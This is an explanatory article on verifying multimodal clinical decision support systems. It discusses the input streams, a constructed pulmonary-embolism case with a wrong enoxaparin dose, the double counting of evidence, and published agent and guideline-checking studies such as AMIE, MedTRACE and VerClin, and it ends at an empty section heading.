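# Clinical decision support that combines symptoms, history, imaging and guidelines, and how it can be verified

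## What does such a system read, and what would it mean to verify it?

Clinical decision support is software that takes in information about a particular patient and returns something to help with a decision about their care, such as a warning, a list of possible diseases or a proposed treatment. Regulators use a narrower definition. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades. The most familiar is probably the alert a doctor sees when prescribing two drugs that interact badly. Newer systems read a patient's complaint, medical record and images together with published clinical guidelines, and return a diagnosis and a plan in ordinary prose.

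Most of these newer systems are built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text. Systems that also read images use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Many developers add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches relevant passages, for example from a guideline, and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

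### What goes in

We call each source of information about a case a stream (researchers often call it a "modality"). The streams are symptoms, the patient's record, images, test results and guidelines. Different people produce them, and they go wrong in different ways.

The patient or a relative describes the symptoms, and someone writes them down for the system to read. Both steps lose information. People forget when the pain began, leave out what embarrasses them, and mostly just answer the questions they are asked. A clinician then condenses ten minutes of talk into a line, and a report that a leg has been sore since the weekend may be recorded as "calf tenderness" or left out.

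The patient record contains notes, diagnoses, drug lists, allergies and letters, written over many years by doctors, nurses, pharmacists and billing staff for different purposes. It tends to be outdated and incomplete in places. Clinicians copy yesterday's note into today's, so old errors spread. A drug stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and treatment at another hospital may never be added.

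A system may read the image a radiographer takes, the report a radiologist writes about it, or both. The image can be badly positioned or come from last year's visit, and the radiologist can miss something. Models can also fail by confidently describing an image that nobody supplied (a mirage) or by tending to follow the text when it disagrees with the image (text dominance).

Laboratory results are less definite than they look. For example, doctors use D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot, to rule out a clot in the lung. The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from the American Heart Association and nine other societies, accepts a threshold that rises with age (age × 10 μg/L) for assays that report in fibrinogen equivalent units. Some laboratories use another unit, which gives roughly half the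 number for the same blood. A program that ignores the unit can therefore rule out a clot in a patient who needed a scan.

Guidelines, unlike the other streams, contain nothing about the patient. A committee, usually from one or more specialist societies, reviews the research and issues graded recommendations. In the embolism guideline, the grades run from 1 (should be done) to 3 (no benefit, or harm), with a letter for the quality of the evidence. Guidelines start to go out of date before they are published. Creager and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2024, added selected studies until April 2025 and published in February 2026. There can also be more than one guideline for the same condition. The European Society of Cardiology's *All ESC Practice Guidelines* still lists a 2019 document as its latest on acute pulmonary embolism, so hospitals on the two sides of the Atlantic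 may be using guidelines published seven years apart. Even with a perfect copy of the right guideline, a system can still retrieve the wrong passage.

### What a user could inspect, from rules to prose

The early programs read only what a person typed in. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It held several hundred if–then rules drawn from specialists, each with a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. A user could type WHY when prompted for a fact, or HOW after a conclusion, to see the rules involved. These explanations were faithful, meaning that they showed the reasoning that actually produced the answer, because the program displayed the same rules it ran. The advice could still be wrong if a rule was bad.

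INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered more than 500 diseases of internal medicine. Each link between a disease and a finding had two numbers, one for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease show it. The program combined these numbers to rank the diseases. Users could still inspect the numbers, though a sum of many weights is harder to dispute than a single rule. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital introduced in the 1980s, also ranked diseases and listed the findings that supported each one and those that would be unusual for it. None of these programs took radiographs as input, so a person had to interpret the image first and enter a finding such as "pleural effusion".

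From about 2016, researchers trained neural networks as image classifiers, using large sets of labelled pictures to teach each one to detect a single condition, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray or diabetic damage in a photograph of the retina. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised one of the retinal systems, IDx-DR, to give a screening result without a specialist reading the image. These networks have no hand-written rules to display. Instead, the user gets a score and sometimes a heat map, which colours the regions that influenced the score most. A highlighted area over the base of the lung could mean that the network detected fluid, but it could equally mean that the network detected the drain a surgeon inserted to remove the fluid.

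Vision-language models, in wide use since about 2023, brought back explanations in words. These read better than MYCIN's, but there is less reason to trust them as explanations, because the model generates them the same way it generates the diagnosis, with no separate trace to base them on.

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, July 2026), a viewpoint that reports no experiment, describes a further step, to agents that plan a sequence of actions, call tools, review the outcome and keep a memory. One example is an agent for optimising a patient's blood-thinning treatment, which would retrieve guidelines, assess the bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend monitoring. The user could check in the agent's log which passages it fetched and which laboratory values it looked up, but not how the model weighed them. Dinc and Ardic would require a clinician's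 approval for high-impact decisions. That safeguard depends on clinicians resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when their own judgement or the evidence should have stopped them.

### A constructed patient

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman weighing 70 kg arrives at an emergency department breathless, with a swollen, tender right calf, two days after a long flight. She has severe kidney disease. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is 22 mL/min, and the normal value for her age is several times higher. She had a stomach bleed four months ago. Her heart rate is 92, and her chest radiograph shows a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

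The system proposes pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, usually after breaking off from a leg vein. It recommends a CT scan with contrast dye. It also recommends full-dose enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin (an injected blood thinner), at 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours. It lists the calf, the flight and the effusion as its reasons.

The suspicion of embolism is sensible, but less secure than it looks. The Wells score, one of the tools that Creager and colleagues list for estimating the chance of embolism before any test, gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg and 3 more if embolism is likelier than the alternatives. Her flight adds no points, because immobilisation counts only from three days. Her total is 6, which the guideline classes as "PE likely" under one grouping and "moderate" under another. The committee recommends imaging when the probability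 is above 50%, but below that, a D-dimer under 680 μg/L (68 × 10) would effectively exclude embolism and spare her the scan. Half of her score also comes from the judgement that embolism is the likeliest explanation, which is the conclusion at issue, so a program that already ranks embolism first will count that item as met.

Creager and colleagues prefer contrast CT to a ventilation/perfusion scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to compare air flow and blood flow in the lungs and needs no contrast dye. They reserve the ventilation/perfusion scan for patients who cannot have CT. Contrast dye can injure failing kidneys, although doctors disagree about how often modern dyes do so, and the imaging recommendations do not list kidney disease as a reason to avoid contrast CT. The CT is therefore defensible, but a proposal that doesn't mention the kidneys leaves out a decision that somebody has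 to make.

The system proposes the wrong dose, 140 mg a day instead of 70 mg. The US label for Apotex's generic *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection*, revised in January 2019, gives 1 mg/kg every 12 hours as a usual hospital regimen, but 1 mg/kg once a day when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. In the 2026 guideline, Creager and colleagues also advise adjusted once-daily dosing for such patients, because the kidneys clear most of the drug, and consider it reasonable to monitor the drug's activity in the blood.

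Apotex lists active major bleeding as a contraindication, but her stomach bleed was four months ago and is no longer active, so the label does not rule out the drug. However, the proposal does not specify whether the injections start before or after the scan. Creager and colleagues support treatment before a delayed scan only when the bleeding risk is low and the suspected embolism is already fairly severe, and they base that advice on expert opinion. Given her kidneys and recent bleed, her bleeding risk is hardly low.

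### Four questions about one output

Verification means checking one output, for one patient, against evidence. It differs from measuring average accuracy over many patients, because a system with a high average can still be wrong about the patient at hand. According to Creager and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the patients whom doctors evaluate for embolism turn out to have one. A program that always answered "no embolism" would be right in more than nine cases out of ten but miss every embolism. Real systems do better than that, and clinicians can use their average accuracy to decide how skeptical to be, but not to detect that a particular 140 mg dose should be 70 mg.

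Verifying the system's output means checking whether it is correct, whether each statement in it has support, whether the plan agrees with the guideline, and whether the stated reasoning is what actually produced the output. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

Correctness depends on whether she has an embolism and whether the scan and the drug would do her more good than harm. The output alone can't settle this, but the scan or the next few weeks might. Suppose the scan finds no clot. Her failing kidneys have let fluid build up, which explains the breathlessness and the effusion, and she tore a calf muscle hauling a suitcase. The diagnosis was wrong, even though every finding the system cited was in the record and the guideline recommends imaging if her score is read as "PE likely".

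A statement is supported if the record or another named source bears it out. A substantial output contains dozens of statements, so developers often leave the checking to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's statement is supported or good. The judge can also be mistaken. Even a supported statement can be false, because its source may be wrong or out of date. If the newest kidney result in her file were eight months old and showed 34 mL/min, "creatinine clearance 34" would be supported but untrue today. The twice-daily dose would then also pass a check against the label, since Apotex recommends no dose reduction between 30 and 50 mL/min. An output can also contain an unsupported statement and still give the right diagnosis. The scan may confirm the clot even though the output said "no history of bleeding", which her record contradicts. That mistake would be serious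 because bleeding is the main danger of giving her heparin.

Guideline concordance is agreement between a proposed plan and what a named guideline recommends for such a patient. It depends on which guideline is used, and on which line of it. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2026 guideline, recommends low-molecular-weight heparin over the older, unfractionated kind in a sentence that does not mention kidneys. Her plan agrees with that sentence but conflicts with the dosing advice in the full guideline. Some developers try to catch such conflicts with an executable guideline, which is rewritten as formal conditions and exclusions that a program can evaluate on a case. Even full concordance would not show that the plan is correct. According to its preamble, the guideline meets patients' needs in "most, but not all, circumstances". A clinician worried about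 her stomach might choose unfractionated heparin, whose effect wears off within hours, and might be right to depart from the guideline.

The remaining question is whether the system's explanation is faithful. It cited the effusion as one of its reasons, and a tester can check this with an image-swap test, replacing the radiograph with a clear one, keeping the question the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. An unchanged diagnosis would prove little, because the calf and the breathlessness may be enough to suggest a clot. It would be more telling if the new output still mentioned an effusion, because the model has then probably taken the word from the radiologist's report in the record, or produced it because effusions often accompany embolism. For the real patient, the other three answers might all still be yes. She may well have the clot, the effusion is on the film, and the plan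 would fit the guideline with the dose corrected and the drug held until the scan. The harm would be to a clinician who took the radiograph as independent confirmation of a diagnosis that came from the text alone.

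## How are the streams combined into one diagnosis and plan?

Doctors mostly combine symptoms, test results and images by judgement, without writing down any numbers. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining them. Most AI systems do not calculate with this rule, but it shows what a correct combination would look like and exposes a common error.

### The odds rule, and counting one fact twice

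The rule uses odds, which are the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that she doesn't. A 15% chance is therefore 0.15/0.85, or odds of about 0.18. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. A finding present in 60% of patients with embolism and 20% of the others has a ratio of 3. Then

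posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

where the prior odds are those before the findings and the posterior odds those after them. Suppose an invented patient has a 15% chance of embolism, and then two findings turn up with ratios of 3 and 2. Her odds rise from 0.176 to 0.529 and then to 1.059, which is a probability of about 51%.

The multiplication is correct only if the findings are independent given the disease, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, either among patients with embolism or among patients without it. If the second finding only restates the first, everyone with the first also has the second, whether or not they have a clot. The second finding's ratio is then 1 once the first is known, so the odds stay at 0.529 and the correct probability is about 35%. Most real pairs of findings are between these two cases, and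 getting the second ratio right requires measuring it among patients who already have the first finding.

The embolism guideline's threshold for imaging is 50%, so the difference between 35% and 51% could change this patient's care. One repeated fact could lead to a scan that a D-dimer test might have made unnecessary.

Medical records often repeat one observation in several documents. Suppose a triage nurse writes "calf swollen". The emergency doctor copies this into her note, and the admitting doctor copies her note into his. The request for a chest radiograph reads "calf swelling, breathless, ?PE", and the radiologist's report begins by repeating the request under "clinical details". A program will find the swollen calf in five documents, although only one person looked at the leg. The radiology report is the most misleading of the five, because a program that treats it as imaging evidence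 will count a symptom as if it came from the radiograph.

A request can also influence the radiologist even if her report repeats none of its words. If she knows her colleagues suspect embolism, she'll look harder for signs of it, and may report a slightly blunted corner of the lung as an effusion when she would otherwise have ignored it. Her finding then partly reflects the suspicion it later seems to confirm, and removing duplicate text wouldn't fix this.

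### Pipelines that work from written findings

In a pipeline, an image model writes its findings in words, and an LLM reads them together with the notes, the test results and perhaps a retrieved guideline. For the 68-year-old woman in the earlier example, the image model might write "small pleural effusion", and the LLM would receive that phrase along with the details about her calf, her flight and her creatinine clearance. A radiologist can compare the phrase with the film, correct it if necessary and rerun the LLM. But the LLM gets nothing from the image except those words. If the image model had low confidence in the effusion and its text leaves that out, the LLM will treat the effusion as definite.

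Some developers leave out the image model and use the radiologist's report. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Vibe Medicine*, do this because they think current models interpret raw images too poorly for complex decisions. Their program converts each report into fields such as the type of examination, the body site, the findings and the conclusion. The fields they list do not include the clinical details, so this step may remove the request repeated in the report, but it does not remove the request's influence on the radiologist.

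*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for acute ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Despite the word "multiagent" in the title, the system is also a pipeline of this kind. It receives each case as one paragraph of text, which can include the history, the examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. One LLM, DeepSeek-R1, summarises the case. The model under test then follows four diagnostic steps, which the developers wrote with neurologists, interventional radiologists and emergency physicians by restructuring existing guidelines. It must then choose one of four answers: a clot-dissolving drug, removal of the clot through the artery, standard medical therapy, or "not an ischaemic stroke". A doctor can read the summary and the steps, and might notice, for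 example, that the summary left out when the symptoms began, which helps decide whether the drug is still an option.

Yan and colleagues tested each model with and without the framework on 1,055 past cases from one hospital, 721 from another, and 144 published case reports, which tend to be difficult. Pooled over the cases, the framework raised accuracy in choosing the treatment from 68.5% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1, from 72.4% to 82.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 46.4% to 54.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. A program that always answered "standard medical therapy" would be right in just over half of the cases. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

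Most of the gain came from the guideline steps, which added 6.3 percentage points over asking for the answer directly, and from the fixed list of answers, which added 3.8. The summary added only 0.6, though it helped more when the models had to name the cause of the stroke, a task where the fixed list made results worse. Some of the improvement may also come from the grading. The unaided models answered in free text, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the program used to interpret it may have misread ambiguous answers. The cases were also tidier than those in a real emergency department. The correct answer was the treatment the patient had received, once two senior clinicians had confirmed that it followed the guidelines, and the study excluded patients with incomplete information or a competing emergency.

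Averaged over the models, the framework reduced invented statements from 33.6% of cases to 20.6%, and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with rates of 10.9% and 14.7% respectively. Yan and colleagues describe these as relatively low and possibly acceptable for decision support. That seems generous for a decision about clot-dissolving drugs, where the omitted fact might be that the patient takes a blood thinner.

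Yan and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1's recommendations to doctors. Twelve physicians decided on treatment for 161 patients admitted between February and May 2025, with or without a recommendation. Their choices matched the final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team 88.6% of the time with a recommendation and 73.1% without one. Junior non-specialists improved the most, from 60.0% to 84.6%. The physicians worked from case files, so the study doesn't show whether any patient did better.

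The number of decisions behind this result is also unclear. According to the methods, one doctor assessed each case once, which gives 161 decisions. But the results are reported as one decision per doctor per case, which could give as many as 1,932. The reported odds ratio for a correct decision is 2.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.27 to 3.60. An interval that narrow fits the larger number. With 161 decisions split evenly between the two arms, a simple calculation from the two percentages gives an interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The recommendation probably helped either way, but with only 161 decisions the size of the benefit would be very uncertain.

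### Models that take the image and the text together

A vision-language model divides the image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and converts these lists into the same form as its representation of words. It then processes patches and words together, so any part of the image can affect how it processes any part of the text, and vice versa. A faint shadow can therefore change the diagnosis even if nobody has described it. But the model also produces no written finding between the input and the answer that someone could check. Developers can extract the model's internal weights, but these numbers have no clear clinical meaning. They can also ask the model to describe the image before it answers. A radiologist can check that description, but it takes a separate test to find out whether the answer depended on the description, or on the image at all.

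*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) adds intermediate results to a model of this type. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviews a patient by text chat. It keeps a written patient profile, which includes symptoms the patient has denied and a list of what is still unknown, and a provisional list of diagnoses that the patient doesn't see. The program repeatedly prompts the model to check whether it has enough information. If not, it asks the patient another question or requests a photograph, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a document. When one arrives, the model has to describe it in detail, for example the shape, colour and distribution of a rash. Once the history seems complete, AMIE asks further questions to test the leading diagnoses, presents a ranked list of five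 to ten and proposes a plan. It also summarises the diagnoses, the plan and the image findings. If all these intermediate results are saved, a reviewer could find the message after which one diagnosis was ranked above another.

Saab and colleagues note that these fixed phases could be too rigid if the patient mentions an allergy or another contraindication after hearing the plan. The woman in the earlier example might mention her stomach bleed only when she hears the words "blood thinner".

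In the comparison, actors played patients in 105 scenarios, once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three of 18 specialists, also blinded, rated each consultation. The scenarios included skin photographs, ECGs or clinical documents, and the developers designed them so that neither the history nor the image was enough for a confident diagnosis. AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians' (p < 0.001), and the specialists and actors rated it higher on 29 of 32 general measures and on seven of nine that concerned the images and documents. Saab, Park and colleagues (2026) give the same counts and call the study exploratory in *Advancing conversational diagnostic AI with multimodal reasoning*, the version that *Nature Medicine* published a year later.

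When the results are divided by type of material, AMIE's lead in diagnostic accuracy was statistically significant only for clinical documents, which were mostly text, such as photographed laboratory reports. For ECGs and skin photographs, where the system has to interpret a picture, the difference could have been chance. Saab and colleagues suggest that the groups were too small, which is plausible with 105 scenarios split three ways. But in a separate simulation, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash played both doctor and patient and also graded the result, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 98% of the document cases and only 28% of the ECG cases. Without the added structure, the figures were 89% and 20%. The study is therefore good evidence that AMIE can run a consultation that includes documents, but much weaker evidence that it combines images with a history better than a doctor does.

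Text chat probably also put the physicians at a disadvantage, since they couldn't examine anyone, and the raters may have recognized AMIE by its style. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, compares a text-only version of AMIE, which Google described before the multimodal one, with 21 primary care physicians in 100 simulated cases. It examines treatment over several visits and doesn't repeat the comparison on images.

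AMIE did better with images and a conversation than the base model did with images alone. Saab and colleagues stress that the improvement doesn't come only from having "two pieces of independent evidence", because AMIE interprets the images and the conversation in light of each other. This probably improves accuracy, since radiologists also benefit from knowing the history. But it also means that AMIE's description of a photograph is not an independent check on the history. If a patient has already called her rash ring-shaped, AMIE may be more likely to describe a ring. A clinician who reads both statements in the summary and counts them as two separate findings would repeat the mistake in the 51% calculation.

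### Agents that call tools and ask for more data

AMIE's requests for photographs already go beyond what Dinc and Ardic call single-step inference, in which a model turns the data it is given directly into an output. An agent with tools chooses an action, such as looking up a kidney result, running a program that outlines abnormalities on a radiograph or searching a guideline, and uses the result to choose the next one. In the earlier example, an agent might find that nobody has measured the woman's D-dimer, request the test, and drop the CT scan if the result is low enough. The agent's log records its lookups and can also show the list of diagnoses after each step. The log is especially useful for finding what the agent never looked up. If it contains no request for creatinine clearance, the enoxaparin dose can't have taken her kidney function into account, unless the value was already in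 the notes.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, which *Nature* also published in June 2026, describes a large system of this kind. MIRA works in a simulated hospital record system and has 11 tools, with more than 85,000 options in total, for ordering tests, prescribing drugs and arranging admissions. Its developers tested it on more than 500 past emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records, while a second model played the patient using the original notes. MIRA performed as well as or better than a group of four board-certified doctors and a second group of four residents and two board-certified doctors. However, The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that the base models for both MIRA and the disease-management version of AMIE were already out of date when the papers appeared. *On-premise medical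 AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (September 2026) adapts MIRA's design to run entirely on local computers, again with a simulated patient.

MedTRACE comes closest to the odds rule. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedTRACE*, start with a set of possible diagnoses and a score for whether the evidence is sufficient. If the score is low, the agent calls a tool that locates abnormalities on the image, retrieves guidelines and similar cases, or extracts findings from text. A verifier then decides whether each new finding supports a diagnosis, contradicts it or is insufficient, and the program stores it together with its source. The probability of each diagnosis changes according to

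new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η(S − C))

where S is the total support for the diagnosis, C the total contradiction, and η a constant that sets how strongly the evidence counts. The program weights each finding by its reliability. Adding numbers in an exponent is the same as multiplying, so each finding acts like a likelihood ratio. The difference is that the weights come from training the model, and nobody has counted how often each finding occurs with and without the disease.

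In one example, shadows on a chest radiograph first suggest pneumonia. The agent then finds a raised BNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart), a normal white cell count, no fever, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and an enlarged heart. The probability of heart failure rises from 39% to 89%, which corresponds to a combined likelihood ratio of about 13. The new diagnosis is sensible, but the size of the increase is harder to justify. A raised BNP, an enlarged heart and atrial fibrillation often occur together in people with long-standing heart disease, including those who are breathless today because of pneumonia. The three findings therefore overlap as evidence, even though none was copied from another.

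MedTRACE guards against plain repetition by storing only findings that don't duplicate earlier ones, but Lu and colleagues don't explain how it recognises a duplicate. A radiologist's report that reflects the doctor's suspicion would probably pass as new. The published formula may also count some findings twice. S and C cover everything in memory at each round, and the old probability already depends on the same memory, so a finding from the first round can count again in the second. Training may largely correct for this. On the benchmarks, MedTRACE's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 9.5 for CARE, the most accurate competing system.

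Those benchmarks consist of past records, chest radiographs and ECGs from public databases. No clinicians took part in the comparison, and no patients, real or simulated, answered questions. MedTRACE, which uses the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 81.7% accuracy, against 77.5% for CARE, a difference of 4.2 percentage points (the "5.4%" improvement in the abstract is relative). A simpler agent with the same model, tools and limit on calls reached 76.8%. MedTRACE's accuracy fell to 78.2% without the verifier and to 78.8% without the evidence memory, so both seem to help. However, Lu and colleagues trained MedTRACE on part of the datasets they tested it on, and they don't say whether the competing agents had the same training. They also didn't test a larger or newer version of the underlying model.

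The same results suggest how many errors a check on the evidence can catch. MedTRACE's diagnosis was wrong in 18.3% of cases. Lu and colleagues report an "unsupported" error rate of 8.3%, meaning wrong diagnoses where the selected evidence didn't match what experts had marked as relevant. If both figures are shares of all cases, then in 10% of cases the diagnosis was wrong even though the evidence matched, compared with 11% for CARE. MedTRACE's advantage over CARE is therefore mostly that it made fewer errors where the evidence didn't match. MedTRACE referred only 12.6% of cases for human review, so even if its diagnosis was wrong in all of those, at least 5.7% of all cases were wrong and went unflagged.

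### Several specialist agents whose opinions are merged

In the fourth design, several agents, perhaps acting as a radiologist, a cardiologist and a pharmacist, give separate opinions. A coordinator merges them by taking a vote, letting the agents debate, or having another model write a conclusion. Users can read each opinion and see where the agents disagreed, which is a useful warning that the case is difficult. A vote is easy to check, but when another model writes the conclusion, users can see which opinion prevailed without really knowing why.

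Whether merging helps depends on how independent the agents' errors are. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right about 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right 70% of the time, and the user sees three specialists agree when there is only one opinion. Agents built on the same model are likely to be closer to the second case. All three agents in the system that Zhang and colleagues describe use one LLM and differ only in their instructions. One diagnoses, one plans treatment and one learns from the results, so they don't vote and the shared model can't produce false agreement there. But a voting panel built the same way would be one model reading the same notes three times. Using different models would help, and so would giving each agent a different stream. An agent that interprets the radiograph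 without seeing the request or the notes would probably be less accurate on its own, but its finding would be much closer to independent evidence.

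## How can a plan be checked against clinical guidelines?

However a system combines its streams, someone can compare its final plan with what a guideline recommends. Most of the work is deciding which recommendation applies to the patient. For the woman with the suspected embolism, a checker that finds the usual dose on the enoxaparin label but misses the exception for failing kidneys will approve the wrong plan.

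Developers mainly check a plan against guidelines in two ways. They retrieve guideline passages, cite them beside the plan and test whether the passages support it, or they compare the plan with an executable guideline.

### Citing a passage and testing whether it supports the plan

A plan's guideline citation may point to a passage that doesn't exist, that recommends something else, or that recommends the treatment for different patients. A program can detect the first error by looking up the passage. The other two are harder to detect, because a clinician or an LLM judge has to read the passage and compare it with the plan and the patient.

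Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 the German guideline and evaluated its treatment recommendations for a rare cancer of the gut wall in *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*. For a patient with a bleeding tumour, the model recommended a targeted drug before surgery and cited two sections of the guideline. Both sections exist, but one covers drug treatment after complete removal of the tumour and the other covers metastatic disease. Neither suggests the drug before surgery for a bleeding tumour. A program that checked only whether the section numbers exist would have accepted the citations.

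A user can spot such errors faster when the guideline page is on the screen. *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about eye disease and displays the relevant pages. The system stores 305 guidelines as images of their 7,001 pages, so tables and flowcharts keep their layout. It splits each question into up to three parts and decides whether each part needs a guideline. If one does, the system retrieves the pages that match it most closely, GPT-5.2 discards the irrelevant ones, and the model answers using the rest.

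If the filter rejects every page, the model answers from memory. This happened for two of the three parts of Chen and colleagues' example, a question about dose adjustment, a drug interaction and electrolyte safety. The system then merged the three answers into one and attached the only page that had passed the filter. Its log records which parts had no source, but a doctor who sees only the answer and the page could easily assume that the page covers the whole answer. Before the answer is written, the filter tests whether a page is relevant to the question, but Chen and colleagues describe no later step that compares the finished answer with the page.

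They tested the system on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, which a model grades against criteria written by doctors. A keyword search found 78 prompts about eyes, 16 of them from the benchmark's hard subset. On those 16, the system scored 38.6% overall, against 29.7% for GPT-5.2 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4 without retrieval. On all 78, it scored 55.2%, against 55.6% for GPT-5.2 and 58.6% for GPT-5.4. Sixteen prompts are too few to show much, and across all 78 the guideline pages didn't raise the score.

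On the hard prompts, the system scored higher than both models for accuracy but only 4.8% for completeness, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 11.4% for GPT-5.4. This weakness probably affects citation checks in general, because they examine what a plan contains and can't detect a recommendation it left out. The plan for the woman with the suspected embolism would pass if it gave the right dose and cited the right line, even if it never mentioned monitoring the drug's activity in her blood.

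Google's AMIE for disease management uses retrieval on a larger scale. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, the preprint of the study that *Nature* published in June 2026, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) gave it 627 British guideline documents from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. For each patient, the program writes up to five search queries and loads an average of about six whole documents into the model's input. Loading whole documents lowers the risk of retrieving a standard dose without an exception that appears two pages later. The model drafts four plans and merges them into one. Developers also restrict the model's output so that the plan's citations must match a permitted format or set of values. This should prevent the model from citing invented documents, but it can still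 cite a real one that doesn't support the plan.

In the comparison with 21 physicians, specialists rated the plan from each of the three visits without knowing whether AMIE or a physician wrote it. They considered AMIE's treatments aligned with the guidelines in 89%, 91% and 93% of cases at the three visits, compared with 75%, 76% and 81% for the physicians. An explicit guideline reference supported AMIE's treatments in 98% to 100% of cases. At the first visit, 98% of cases had such a reference but 89% were rated as aligned, so in at least 9% of cases the specialists didn't consider the treatments aligned even though they had a reference.

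The physicians came from Canada and India, but the guidelines were British. They had access to the same documents and were told to use them, but a Canadian physician who followed Canadian guidelines could have lost marks. The scenario writers also built each case around one NICE document and one BMJ document, and derived the reference plan from them. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can find and follow the right guideline when there is one, but weaker evidence of how it would handle patients whom no guideline quite fits. The part of AMIE that talks to patients ran on an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

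Palepu and colleagues also tested doctors and AMIE on four-option multiple-choice questions about drug labels. On the questions that pharmacists rated trivial or easy, the physicians got 67.4% right when given the correct label, and AMIE got 73.8% right when it could look the label up. Retrieving the right text is therefore only part of the task for both doctors and models.

### Rewriting the guideline as conditions

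In 1989, researchers met at the Arden Homestead in New York State and drafted the Arden Syntax, a format for writing medical rules that computers could share. It divides medical knowledge into small modules, each containing the logic for one decision, such as an alert when a patient's potassium is dangerously low. These modules work better for alerts than for guidelines that cover months of treatment. Each hospital also had to write its own connection between a module and its database, because hospitals stored potassium results in different ways.

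Later formats represented whole guidelines. In 1998, teams at Columbia, Harvard and Stanford published the Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF), which describes a guideline as a flowchart of decisions and actions so that hospitals can share it. In London, John Fox and colleagues at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund developed PROforma, which describes care as plans, decisions, actions and enquiries, and makes a decision by weighing arguments for and against each option. In the early 2000s, researchers in the European project Protocure translated guidelines on newborn jaundice and diabetes into a formal language. They then used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test whether the guidelines had the properties their writers intended. The researchers found ambiguities, gaps and inconsistencies in the guidelines.

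All of this took a lot of specialist labour, and many of the translations became outdated when the guidelines changed. LLMs now do much of the translating. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that turns guideline text into a decision tree and uses the tree to produce test cases. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses executable guidelines to train a model. This may improve the model's answers, but users can't inspect the rules once they are inside the model.

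*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents VerClin, which keeps guideline rules outside the model. An LLM extracts triggers, which are conditions that make a guideline relevant, and exclusions, which are conditions that rule it out. It also sorts the triggers into strong, moderate and weak. Another LLM step splits the patient's conversation into separate claims, each with the person it concerns, the time, any number and unit, and the exact words it came from. An ordinary program then compares the claims with the conditions, so the same claims always produce the same result.

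The program gives each condition one of four values. "Entailed" means that the case proves it, "contradicted" that the case disproves it, "both" that the evidence conflicts, and "unknown" that the case doesn't settle it. Most conditions in a guideline consist of smaller ones joined by "and" or "or". Two entailed conditions give an entailed result either way, and likewise for the other values. The mixed pairs combine as follows:

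| Values of the two conditions | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| entailed, contradicted | contradicted | entailed |
| entailed, unknown | unknown | entailed |
| contradicted, unknown | contradicted | unknown |
| both, entailed | both | entailed |
| both, contradicted | contradicted | both |
| both, unknown | both | both |

These rules mostly follow ordinary reasoning. If a guideline requires both fever and a cough, and the patient has no fever, nobody needs to ask about the cough. If it requires fever or a cough, either one is enough.

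When a guideline's trigger is entailed, its exclusions determine whether it matches. An entailed exclusion prevents the match. If the evidence for an exclusion conflicts ("both"), the program marks the guideline as unresolved. If an exclusion is unknown, the guideline still matches, because Fan and colleagues want the system to raise dangerous possibilities even when information is incomplete. Medical notes rarely state that each possible contraindication is absent, so if every unknown exclusion cancelled a match, the program would discard most of its guidance, especially for newly arrived patients about whom little is known.

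### The heparin dose as a set of rules

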